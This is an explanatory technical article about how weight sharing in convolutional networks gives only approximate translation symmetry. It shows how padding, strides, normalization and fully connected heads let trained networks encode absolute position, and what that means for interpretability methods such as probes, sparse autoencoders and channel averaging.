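# How Trained Networks Break Translation Symmetry, and What This Does to Their Interpretation

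## What weight sharing promises and what interpretation methods take from it

A convolutional neural network, a type most common in image recognition, applies the same small set of learned weights at every position of its input. This practice, called weight sharing, keeps the number of weights low. It is also supposed to give the network translation symmetry, which means that the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. Trained networks often lack this symmetry. Image borders, the steps that shrink the network's internal grids, and other ordinary design choices let a network detect absolute position, meaning where something lies relative to the frame. This is a problem for people who try to work out what a network's internal parts detect and how they produce the output, because many of their methods rely on the symmetry.

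### A bar, a filter and a feature map

In this example, a 5 × 5 pixel image is black (0) except for a vertical bar of three white pixels (1) in the second column. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. The filter here has positive weights in its centre column and negative weights on both sides, so thin vertical lines produce a high sum.

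```
image           filter          feature map
0 0 0 0 0                       0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0       -1  1 -1        0 2 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0       -1  1 -1        0 3 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0       -1  1 -1        0 2 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0                       0 1 0 0 0
```

The grid on the right is the feature map. It shows the filter's activations at all positions after rectification, the usual next step, has replaced negative sums with zero. One learned detector of this kind is called a channel. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all their maps as input.

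A 3 × 3 filter fits inside a 5 × 5 image in only nine places, so without padding the output would be 3 × 3. To keep the full size, the layer first surrounds the image with a border of zeros, which is called zero padding. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers with 5 × 5 filters, which without padding cut a 240 × 240 pixel image to 200 × 200, a loss of 30% of its pixels. The stride is how far the filter moves at each step. With padding and a stride of two, the 3 × 3 filter is centered only on rows and columns 1, 3 and 5 of the image, so the output shrinks to 3 × 3. In general, an input of width i, a filter of width k, p zeros on each side and stride s give an output of width ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

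Each cell of the map depends on nine pixels, its receptive field. A cell in a second 3 × 3 layer would depend on 5 × 5 pixels, and strides widen the field further. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated a field 483 pixels wide for the last feature map of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier whose combined stride is 32. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so every cell of that map has the whole image in its receptive field, along with padding beyond all four edges.

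Pooling replaces each patch of a feature map with its maximum or mean. Global average pooling takes the mean of the entire map, which reduces each channel to a single number. For the bar, this number is (1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1)/25 = 0.36. Many classifiers pass only these means to the final layer, which picks the class.

### Equivariance and invariance

If the bar moves one column to the right, the column of activations moves with it, so the 3 at row 3, column 2 moves to row 3, column 3. The mean is still 0.36.

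Translation equivariance means f(T x) = T f(x), where x is the image, T is a shift and f is a layer or a whole network. Shifting the input shifts the output by the corresponding amount. Translation invariance means f(T x) = f(x), so shifting the input doesn't change the output. The feature map is equivariant here and its mean is invariant. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, use a slightly wider definition, f(T x) = T′ f(x), in which the two shifts may differ. This covers a stride-two layer, where shifting the image by two pixels shifts the map by one cell. Under this definition, invariance is the special case where T′ does nothing.

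Equivariance and invariance are easy to confuse. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) say this confusion is partly why people commonly believe that these networks are designed to recognize an object anywhere in an image.

For a single convolution on a grid without edges, equivariance holds exactly, and the proof is short. Let w[q] be the weight at offset q from the filter's centre. The output at position p is

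f(x)[p] = Σ_q w[q] · x[p + q].

A shift by t turns the image into (T x)[p] = x[p − t]. Feeding in the shifted image gives

f(T x)[p] = Σ_q w[q] · x[p + q − t] = f(x)[p − t] = (T f(x))[p].

The proof requires that w[q] not depend on p, which is weight sharing. It also requires the pixel x[p + q − t] to exist for every p, which only a grid without edges guarantees. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (2016) explains the result in plainer terms. A shifted image contains the same pixel neighbourhoods, all displaced by the same amount, so a fixed operation on neighbourhoods must give the same answers in the displaced places. Cohen and Welling extend the result to deep stacks. Rectification, pooling without a stride, and adding the same constant at every position of a map all commute with shifts.

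For real networks, the theorem's conditions matter more than the theorem itself. McGreivy and Hakim (2022) point out in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* that the symmetry holds only for shifts by whole pixels, even with no border and no downsampling. With a stride of two, it holds only for shifts by an even number of pixels. For example, the strided version of the bar detector has a peak output of 3 when the bar is in column 3, but outputs only zeros when the bar is in column 2.

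The edge of the grid also breaks translation symmetry. When the original bar moves up by one row, the mean of the unstrided map drops from 0.36 to 0.32, because one cell of the response falls off the top. Theorists can avoid this by wrapping the grid around, so that whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) defines translation that way. Ordinary networks do not wrap, and their equivariance is approximate at best.

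Global average pooling does not guarantee translation invariance either. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on objects at one place on a canvas and tested them across the rest of it. Without earlier training on photographs, VGG16, an older classifier, reached about 98% accuracy once they added global average pooling. ResNet-50 failed the same test even though it has this pooling built in. Its errors formed a checkerboard, a pattern that other researchers generally attribute to strides.

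### What interpreters build on the promise

Weight sharing could greatly reduce the work of interpreting a network. The last feature maps of ResNet-50 hold 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, which makes 100,352 activations for each image. An interpreter would need to explain only the 2,048 channels if three assumptions hold: a channel means the same thing at every position, averaging over positions loses only location, and a finding at one position holds at all others.

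If a layer is exactly equivariant to translation, a detector means the same thing at every position, in the sense that its activation at any cell is the same function of the content around that cell. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an influential article on visualizing networks, presents a layer as a cube of activations, with position along two axes and detectors along the third. This picture suggests that a reader can name a detector once and use that name at every position.

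The assumption about averages is only loosely true, even for an ideal network. Two images that differ only by a shift have the same channel mean, but the bar's response of 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 also has the same mean as a single active cell with a value of 9. The mean therefore cannot distinguish a strong local response from a weak wide one. It also discards arrangement: Cohen and Welling observe that invariant features cannot show whether the parts of an object are in the right places relative to one another. If equivariance fails as well, the mean combines cells that respond differently to the same content, and this cannot be detected from the mean alone.

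Generalizing a finding from one position to all others requires the strongest assumption, at least when the finding concerns the output, because the layers after the channel must then treat positions alike too. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, note that fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every cell, can exploit absolute position directly, and older classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG end in such layers. In these networks, a curve detector could respond identically to curves everywhere, but its response could still push the classification one way on the left of the image and another way on the right.

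Channel averaging is the simplest method that relies on these assumptions. An analyst scores each channel by its average activation on a set of images, or by the effect of switching the entire channel off. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, which covers the study of single units in vision networks, counts a whole channel as one unit. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's frozen activations. Very often it uses the same weights for all cells, with each cell's channel values serving as a separate training example. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples with a concept, such as stripes, from examples without it. If the analyst averages the activations over positions first, the direction has one entry per channel and none for position.

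Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, often with the same weights at every position. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on activations from an early image classifier, sampled from ten positions in each training image and then shuffled. The *activation atlas*, a visual map of what a classifier's layers detect, starts with activations from one randomly chosen position in each of a million images. Both ways of sampling are reasonable if positions are interchangeable.

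Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove that reordering an image's patches in any way, along with their codes, leaves the value of the standard SAE training objective exactly the same. They study vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply the same weights to each, with an added signal for position. The activations, however, do depend on patch position. When the researchers averaged them over images, separately for each patch position, and projected the averages onto their main directions of variation, the result still resembled the image grid.

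A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Most work on circuits now concerns language models, which share weights across the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words). Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that automatic methods for finding circuits commonly add up a connection's scores over all positions, then keep or drop it at all of them.

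### Reading position, using it and breaking equivariance

Saying that a network "knows" position can mean that position is readable from the features, that the network uses it, or that the features do not shift with the input. None of these claims implies the others.

An equivariant feature map shows where an object is. In the example, the peak moves from column 2 to column 3 when the bar shifts. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Capsules*, call this place-coded equivariance, because a moving object changes which units are active. Being able to decode the object's location from an entire feature map with a probe is therefore not evidence of broken symmetry. The symmetry would be broken if the activation at the corresponding cell changed, for instance from 3 to 2. In the example, the bar gave a 3 before the shift and a 3 one column over after it.

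A stricter test has the probe predict a cell's position from that cell's channel values alone. Success is stronger evidence, but the probe could still be relying on image content, because photographs are not uniform. Kayhan and van Gemert mention that the sky tends to be at the top and a sofa at the bottom, so even a perfectly equivariant sky detector would give the probe a good clue about height in the frame. The same caveat applies to the grid-like averages that Mencattini and colleagues saw. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, remove this clue from image content by shuffling the patch contents while leaving the position signal in place. In one of their models, the probe still identified the exact patch, out of 196, in 99.7% of cases.

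Even that figure doesn't show whether the classifier uses the information. To test this, Mannes and colleagues moved the features that carry position from patch to patch without changing the image. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, fell by 24 to 31 percentage points across four models, and it fell less under matched control interventions. This is good evidence that these networks use position, but their designers supply it explicitly, whereas an ordinary convolutional network would have to learn it.

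A network can also use absolute position while its features stay equivariant. Fully connected layers on top of an ideal convolutional stack can do this because they have separate weights for each cell, even though the features are computed the same way at every cell. Conversely, features can fail to shift with the input without revealing where anything is. The stride-two bar detector loses its response when the bar moves from column 3 to column 2, so it is not equivariant. Yet its average over positions is the same for a bar in column 1, 3 or 5 and zero for a bar in column 2 or 4, so the average indicates only whether the column number is odd or even.

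## Finding where an architecture lets absolute position in

Most of the places where absolute position can enter a network are visible in its layer list, the description of the architecture that comes with a published model, so an interpreter can check them without running the network. The table shows what to look up and gives the answers for two classifiers from the previous section, ResNet-50 and VGG16, at the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels.

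| What to look up | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as an extra input | No | No |
| Padding for filters wider than one cell | Zeros | Zeros |
| Equal use of padding on all sides at 224 pixels | No | Yes |
| Product of all strides | 32 | 32 |
| Normalization over positions when the finished network runs | No | No normalization layers |
| Final layers | Global average pooling | Flattened map and fully connected layers |

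Coordinate inputs are the easiest route to spot. *Beyond Convolution* (2026), a taxonomy of layer types, describes coordinate convolution (CoordConv), which adds channels containing each cell's coordinates so that a network can break translation equivariance on purpose. The other rows cover ordinary design choices that can break it by accident. They show only that position can enter, and experiments are needed to determine whether the trained network uses it.

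### What a border does to a pulse

Consider a row of five cells and a filter of width three that copies each cell's right neighbour (weights 0, 0, 1). With one zero of padding at each end, a single active cell, or pulse, gives these outputs:

```
                   input        output       maximum
pulse at cell 1    1 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0
pulse at cell 5    0 0 0 0 1    0 0 0 1 0    1
```

The filter moves any pulse one cell to the left. A pulse at cell 1 disappears because cell 0 is outside the output. Global max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a map, then gives 0 for a pulse at cell 1 and 1 for a pulse at cell 5. The result depends on where the pulse was, even though the filter has the same weights everywhere and the pooling ignores position. Two such layers lose pulses at cells 1 and 2, and three lose pulses at cells 1 to 3, so a deep enough stack can put the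 boundary between lost and surviving pulses anywhere in the row.

Kayhan and van Gemert showed that ordinary training can produce such solutions. They placed the same image patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a larger image and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 filter and zero padding, followed by rectification and global max pooling. It classified the location perfectly, whereas a translation-invariant network would have performed at chance.

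This result contradicts the common description of global pooling as collapsing all spatial position. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it this way in a code comment for a small shape classifier, which uses two padded 5 × 5 convolutions and global max pooling. Kayhan and van Gemert's network had nearly the same components.

Their explanation is based on how often a convolution uses each input cell. On a row without edges, a filter of width 2k + 1 covers every cell 2k + 1 times. With edges, the count depends on the padding. Circular padding fills each border with values from the opposite side. Full padding adds 2k zeros at each end, so the filter is also applied at positions where it only partly overlaps the row, and a filter of width three produces seven output cells from a five-cell row. The table gives the counts for this example, along with results from an experiment by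 Kayhan and van Gemert.

| Border handling | Uses of cells 1 to 5 | Accuracy, training layout | Accuracy, swapped layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, same output size | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full zero padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% |

In the experiment, a four-layer network had to classify black images by whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. Vertical position was irrelevant to the task, but in the training images one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. The swapped test set reversed this. The unpadded network scored 0.2% on that set, where guessing would give 50%, so it had learned vertical position and nothing about the order of the colours. The two networks with equal counts scored the same on both layouts. Circular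 padding reduced accuracy, which Kayhan and van Gemert attribute to content wrapping around to the wrong side of the image.

Equal counts aren't always enough, however. Symmetric mirror padding, which reflects the outermost cells into the border, also uses every cell three times, but *MIND THE PAD* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) points out that it doesn't apply the filter's weights equally. In the five-cell row, cell 1 is multiplied by the left weight twice, by the centre weight once and never by the right weight. The copying filter therefore still loses a pulse at cell 1 and keeps one at cell 5. It is safer to check whether every weight is applied to every cell, as happens with circular and full padding.

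The differences are larger in two dimensions. With a 3 × 3 filter, a corner pixel contributes to one output without padding, four with same-size padding and nine with full padding. A pixel well inside the image always contributes to nine. Alsallakh and colleagues note that under same-size zero padding these differences grow exponentially from layer to layer. To see the result for a whole network, they suggest setting all its weights to 1 and counting the paths from each input pixel to the last convolutional layer.

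### Dropped outputs and visible padding

The copying filter relies on a dropped output, meaning a response that would have fallen outside the map. A border can also reveal position because the padding itself is visible to nearby cells. Suppose the filter subtracts each cell's left neighbour from the cell (weights −1, 1, 0) and the input is uniform:

```
input                  1 1 1 1 1
output, zero padding   1 0 0 0 0
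output, no padding       0 0 0
```

With zero padding, the output marks the left end of a row whose cells are all identical, and later layers can copy this mark inward. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) describes the same effect in image generators, where the number of zeros in the patch around a pixel indicates how close the pixel is to the boundary. Even a black image can produce the mark, because the constants that layers add to their outputs usually make later maps nonzero. When Alsallakh and colleagues fed a black image to a traffic-light detector, a one-pixel rim appeared in the second layer's average map.

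The distinction between dropped outputs and visible padding resolves an apparent contradiction between two papers. Kayhan and van Gemert concluded that convolution without padding is the most exposed to absolute position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, concluded that the position information comes from padding. They trained a small probe to predict horizontal position from VGG16's frozen features. The rank correlation between the predicted and true positions was 0.74 with padding in the network and 0.38 after they removed it. When they applied the same probe directly to images, it scored 0.01 with no padding in the probe, 0.27 with one ring of zero padding and 0.40 with two.

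The two groups measured different things. A probe that predicts a position for each cell depends on differences between cells. In an unpadded network without strides, every output cell applies the same function to a complete window of real pixels, so only image content can reveal where the cell is. A classifier with global pooling depends on the response to an object over the whole map, which can change when the object is near an edge because fewer windows cover it. Removing the padding ensures that no window contains padding, but it increases the number of dropped outputs.

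Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) went further in a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, writing that "a lack of padding precludes position encoding". This is too strong as a general rule. The correlation of 0.38 in the earlier experiment is well above zero, although image content may account for some of it. The unpadded network in the red and green test also relied entirely on position.

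The follow-up also found that zero padding gives a network more position information than reflected, replicated or circular padding. One likely reason is that these alternatives fill the border with values from the map, so a uniform input stays uniform. Full padding keeps every output, but its zeros affect later layers, so a probe on single cells could still find the border. Equal accuracy on the two layouts of the red and green test doesn't rule this out.

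Designers may benefit from visible padding without planning to. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone-navigation network that expresses each cell's inputs and outputs in that cell's own coordinate frame, which acts as a position signal. Removing these frames made no noticeable difference to performance, which the paper attributes to zero padding supplying position instead. This is plausible, but removing them would also have made no noticeable difference if the task needed little position information.

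### How far the border reaches

A filter of odd width k reaches (k − 1)/2 cells to each side. Multiplying that reach by the product of all earlier strides converts it to input pixels, and adding the results for all layers gives the distance over which a border can affect a cell. The last map of ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 pixels, so the distance is 241 pixels, which is more than the width of the image.

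*Don't Think It Twice* (2024), a study of networks that process streaming sensor signals, measures how far the effect of padding reaches. It replaces the learned weights with averaging filters and feeds in a constant signal of 1. Only zeros from the padding can lower an average, so the padding has affected every activation below 1. In a network whose filters were wide relative to its feature maps, more than half the activations were affected after the fifth layer. In a shallower network with smaller filters, the share was 3.12% at the last layer.

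A network cannot always extract position at a location within reach of the border. To test this, Kayhan and van Gemert returned to the two-corner task, placing 56-pixel photographs in the corners of a black 112-pixel square and surrounding the square with a black frame up to 512 pixels wide. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is 33 pixels wide, failed when the photographs were far from the border. ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a frame of 128 pixels, which is more than the 112 pixels between the center of a standard 224-pixel image and its nearest edge. Networks with random convolutional weights succeeded only fairly close to the border. Networks trained on ImageNet succeeded farther from it, although they had not been trained to report location, and networks trained on the task itself did best.

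Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that a network run on a cropped image has no access to where the crop came from, but that activations cropped from a feature map of the full image may still contain this information. Many interpretation methods take their samples in the second way, including the sparse autoencoders and activation atlases described earlier.

### Padding on one side only

Strides can make a network use its padding unevenly. In a row of five cells, a filter of width three with a stride of two is centred on cells 1, 3 and 5, so it uses the zero at each end. In a row of six cells the centres are the same, so the last window covers cells 4, 5 and 6 and never reaches the zero on the right.

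Alsallakh and colleagues derived the input sizes that avoid this. A layer with filter width k, stride s and p zeros on each side uses its padding evenly if

input width = s · (output width − 1) + k − 2p.

ResNets have five downsampling layers, all with a stride of two. The first has a 7 × 7 filter and three zeros on each side, and the others have 3 × 3 filters and one zero, so k − 2p is always 1. Each layer therefore needs an input width of 2h − 1, where h is its output width. Applying this five times gives 32a + 1 for the whole network, where a is any positive whole number. The standard size of 224 does not fit, but 225 does:

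```
224 → 112 → 56 → 28 → 14 → 7     zeros at the top and left only
225 → 113 → 57 → 29 → 15 → 8     zeros on all four sides
```

In a ResNet trained at 224 pixels, zeros therefore fall along the top and left edges of the filters more often than along the bottom and right. This affects the learned weights. When Alsallakh and colleagues averaged all the 3 × 3 filters in each layer of several pretrained ResNets, a few of the average filters, next to downsampling layers, were strikingly lopsided. Retraining at 225 pixels removed most of the asymmetry. The extra pixel was a constant placed on a randomly chosen side, so it added no image information.

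Accuracy on ImageNet also rose in all five networks that they retrained:

| Network | 224 × 224 | 225 × 225 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

The gains are small, between 0.30 and 0.61 percentage points, and the comparison gives only one figure for each network and input size. The larger input also increases the last feature map from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8 cells, which may account for part of the improvement. The evidence about the filters is stronger. ResNets trained at 224 pixels with circular padding had highly symmetric average filters, which suggests that the lopsidedness comes from zero padding and not from the input size alone.

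The correct input size depends on the architecture. VGG16 shrinks its maps with five unpadded 2 × 2 max pooling layers, each of which needs an even input width. The right size is therefore 224, and at 225 the first pooling layer drops the last row and column. VGG16's average filters stayed mostly symmetric even when Alsallakh and colleagues trained it at 225, because the pooling layers have no padding to apply unevenly.

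Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that uneven padding may partly explain why earlier studies found position information in convolutional networks. It can't be the whole explanation, because VGG16 uses its padding evenly at 224 pixels, the input size at which Islam, Jia and Bruce read position from it, and Kayhan and van Gemert's one-layer network did no downsampling.

An interpreter should apply the formula to the analysis images as well as the training images. ResNet-50's pattern of paths from input to output is symmetric at 257 pixels but skewed at 256.

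### Downsampling and the mean

As the stride-two bar detector in the previous section showed, a stride breaks translation symmetry even without a border. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max pooling over pairs of cells, on a row that wraps around at the ends:

```
input               0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1
maximum of pairs     0   1   0   1      mean 0.5

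shifted one cell    0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0
maximum of pairs     1   1   1   1      mean 1
```

A one-cell shift doubles the mean. If this were a channel in a trained network, an analyst who scored it by average activation would conclude that the second image contained twice as much of the feature.

Zhang shows what goes wrong by dividing max pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum of every overlapping pair, which turns the original row into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and this result shifts along with the input. The second keeps every other value, which gives either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on the shift. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes the problem in average pooling and strided convolution to always keeping the same grid positions, whatever the input. In its example, the row 0, 1, 2, 3, … pools to 1, 3, 5, …, but after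 a one-cell shift it pools to 2, 4, 6, …, which shares no values with the first result.

*Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025), which is about physics simulations on grids that wrap around, proves that a convolution with stride s is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. Strides multiply across layers, so in ResNet-50, where the product is 32, the guarantee covers only one in 1,024 two-dimensional shifts. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) give a factor of 60 for another classifier, InceptionResNetV2, which leaves one shift in 3,600.

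Global average pooling can still give the right answer for the remaining shifts, but only if the maps are smooth enough. Azulay and Weiss use a condition called shiftability. A map r is shiftable if linear interpolation can recover all its values from those that the stride keeps:

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) · r(x_i),

where the x_i are the positions kept and B is the interpolation function. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

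Σ_x r(x) = K · Σ_i r(x_i),

where K is a constant. The left side is the sum over the full map before subsampling, which a shift does not change. The sum over the kept positions therefore can't change either, and nor can their mean.

By the sampling theorem, a map is shiftable only if the stride samples it at least twice per cycle of its highest spatial frequency. A detector that responds only when a part is exactly at its centre, such as the stride-two bar detector, fails this condition. A detector with a broad response can pass, which is why Zhang proposes blurring maps before subsampling them. The layer list gives the strides but not the sharpness of the maps, so an interpreter also has to look at some activations just before each downsampling step.

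Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a classifier's top prediction. For VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the prediction changed in 5% to 14% of cases when they shifted the crop taken from a larger photograph, and in 11% to 29% when they shrank the photograph and moved it on a black background. The second test keeps the whole photograph in view, but its images are unlike most of those the networks trained on. Azulay and Weiss also attached classifiers to intermediate layers, and found that the rate was below 5% for early layers and rose with depth.

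*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) confirms that global average pooling leaves a periodic error. In small networks with this kind of pooling, tested on shifted handwritten digits, accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the earlier pooling layers' window size and fell in between. Changing the window from two cells to three or four changed the period to match. A version of VGG16 with global average pooling also showed faint vertical bands of lower accuracy, though at an input size of 128 pixels its accuracy dropped by at most about 4 percentage points.

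A network can use a periodic error to locate an object relative to the sampling grid, but not to tell whether the object is at the top or the bottom of the image. For that, it needs something that differs between the two ends, such as a border. This may be why the circular network in the red and green test scored the same on both layouts, even though three of its four layers had a stride of two.

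### Normalization beyond the receptive field

Normalization layers rescale each activation z to γ(z − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned for each channel. Their effect on position depends on which activations contribute to μ and σ. InstanceNorm uses all the positions of one channel in one image, and GroupNorm uses all the positions of several channels in one image. During training, BatchNorm uses all the positions of one channel across a batch of images, but afterward it normally uses stored averages.

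If μ and σ are computed over all positions, a change in one cell affects every other cell in the map. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spooky Action at a Distance* that a network can use this to carry information about position well beyond its receptive field. They trained one-dimensional networks with 32 layers and filters of width five, which gives a reach of 64 cells on each side. The input was a row of 600 random numbers, and the target for every input was the same straight line, from −0.5 at the first cell to 0.5 at the last. The random numbers contain no information about position, so the networks could get it only from the zero padding at the ends.

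Without normalization, the network could locate cells only within about 64 cells of either end of the row. Its outputs in the middle stayed close to zero, the average position. With InstanceNorm, it located every cell, but the criterion was lenient. A cell counted as located if its average output differed from every other cell's in a statistical test on millions of predictions, although individual predictions still varied.

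Pfrommer and colleagues propose that the network uses overlapping receptive fields to target particular cells, even though a change in μ affects all cells at once. Two nearby cells share part of their input, and in random data this shared stretch is practically unique. A cell near the border can therefore alter μ and σ in a way that depends on the shared stretch, and only a cell with the same stretch in its own field can use the change. One such step could carry information about position at most 3 × 64 = 192 cells from an end. The middle of the row is 300 cells away, so the network must have repeated the process over several layers.

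They tested this explanation by giving a network two separate rows of 129 numbers. The rows had no padding and only the normalization in common. The network had to output −1 for one row and 1 for the other. It did no better than always answering 0 until the end of one row matched the start of the other over about half their length. Then the error fell almost to zero. This supports the explanation but doesn't show that the 600-cell network works in exactly this way.

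Normalization doesn't break translation symmetry by itself. On a grid without edges, shifting a feature map leaves its mean and standard deviation unchanged, so even a network with InstanceNorm remains equivariant. But normalization spreads position information that has entered elsewhere, so an audit can't assume that a border affects only the units whose receptive fields include it.

The type of normalization makes a large difference. With GroupNorm, information about position travelled further as Pfrommer and colleagues increased the number of groups, since each group adds a mean and a standard deviation that the network can manipulate. BatchNorm also carried position in a test with 250 cells and batches of four, but the effect disappeared when they switched to the stored averages. ResNet-50 uses BatchNorm with stored averages when it classifies images, so position can't spread this way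 unless an analyst collects activations while the network is in training mode.

Pfrommer and colleagues trained their networks specifically to report position, so their result shows what the architecture permits, not what an ordinary classifier learns. The result also depends on the content of the input, since normalization carried no position information on uniform inputs, where no part stands out. It is most relevant to networks whose designers rely on a limited receptive field, such as a robot-planning model with GroupNorm that is supposed to assemble new routes from separately learned pieces.

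### Flattened heads

Fully connected layers can use position even when their input features are perfectly equivariant, because they have a separate weight for every cell. A flattening step first turns the maps into one long list. VGG16's last maps have 7 × 7 cells and 512 channels, so each unit in its first fully connected layer has 25,088 weights, 49 for every channel. Readers can spot this design in a layer list by looking for a flatten or reshape step between the last convolutional or pooling layer and the first fully connected one.

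Alabau-Bosque and colleagues call fully connected layers the primary source of sensitivity to position. To test this, they kept VGG16's pretrained convolutional layers fixed and compared different heads on 160 ImageNet classes. They shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction and tiled them to avoid black borders. With a head that flattened the last feature maps, accuracy was on average 9 percentage points lower than for centred images. Global average pooling of those maps reduced the drop to 6 points, and combining averages from several depths reduced it to 5.

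A fourth version added these averages but kept the flattened maps, and it still lost 9 points. Adding averages therefore doesn't help if the head can still use the separate weights. But removing those weights eliminated less than half of the loss, so they are probably not its main source. The rest may come partly from the padding and strides in the convolutional layers and partly from the tiling, which can cut an object in two and move part of it to the opposite side of the image.

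## Testing whether a trained network encodes absolute position

Researchers usually use a read-out test to find out whether a trained network's features encode absolute position, since a list of its layers can't show this. They freeze the network, feed it images, and train a small probe to predict a map of coordinates from its feature maps. The target map is the same for every image, for example a ramp that rises from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Because the target doesn't depend on the image's content, the probe can succeed only if the features vary consistently with position.

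A probe could predict position from the features because the network detects the image frame, or because photographs tend to have similar things in similar places. The test therefore needs controls, starting with the same probe trained on raw pixels.

### Reading a ramp from frozen features

Islam and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on VGG16 and ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, both trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They took feature maps from five depths of each network, resized them all to 28 × 28 cells and stacked them. The probe was a single 3 × 3 convolution without padding. They trained it on 10,533 photographs and tested it on the separate PASCAL-S photographs and on plain black, white and random-noise images.

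The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true horizontal positions. It is 1 if the predictions put all places in the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to the true order.

| Test images | Probe on pixels | Probe on VGG16 | Probe on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.012 | 0.742 | 0.933 |
| Black | 0.000 | 0.751 | 0.987 |
| White | 0.000 | 0.873 | 0.994 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0.591 | 0.973 |

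On photographs, the pixel probe's average error was 0.251 of the image width, the same as if it had predicted 0.5 everywhere. The average error was 0.149 for VGG16 and 0.084 for ResNet-152, or about 33 and 19 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

The pixel probe is a limited control because its window is too small to recognize a sky or a sofa, whereas a probe on VGG16 can use the network's detectors for both. The pixel probe's failure shows that a probe doesn't create position information by itself, but the VGG16 probe could still infer position from image content. Plain images rule this out because a black image, for example, has no content, so any position that the probe reads from it must come from how the network handles the image's borders.

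Image content even seems to interfere with predicting position. Both networks scored higher on plain white images than on photographs, and Islam and colleagues found that ResNet-152 made its largest errors on objects such as faces, cats and airplanes.

The score also depends on the probe. With a 1 × 1 filter, which reads each cell of the stacked maps separately, the correlation for VGG16 was 0.542. It rose to 0.742 with a 3 × 3 filter and 0.828 with a 7 × 7 filter. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same kind of probe.

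The probe predicted position better from deeper layers. When it used one block at a time, the correlation rose from 0.101 in VGG16's first block to 0.344, 0.472, 0.610 and 0.657 in the next four. Deeper blocks have more channels, which gives the probe more inputs, but the correlation still rose between the last two blocks, which both have 512. One would expect this if each layer carries the effect of the border further inward.

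None of these results separates what the network learned from what its architecture would provide with any weights. Islam and colleagues did not test an untrained network, and Kayhan and van Gemert found that random filters are enough to locate an image patch fairly close to the border. But there is indirect evidence that training matters. A VGG16 trained to pick out the most eye-catching object in an image scored 0.969, and one trained for segmentation (labelling every pixel) scored 0.982. Both had the same convolutional architecture as the classifier that scored 0.742, so the difference must come from the training.

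### Removing the padding and replacing it

Removing VGG16's padding roughly halved the correlation for the horizontal ramp (see the previous section). Islam and colleagues also used a target with a single peak in the middle of the image, for which the correlation fell from 0.814 to 0.359. These drops fit the idea that position information comes from the border, but removing the padding also makes the feature maps smaller, and the filters were trained with padding in place.

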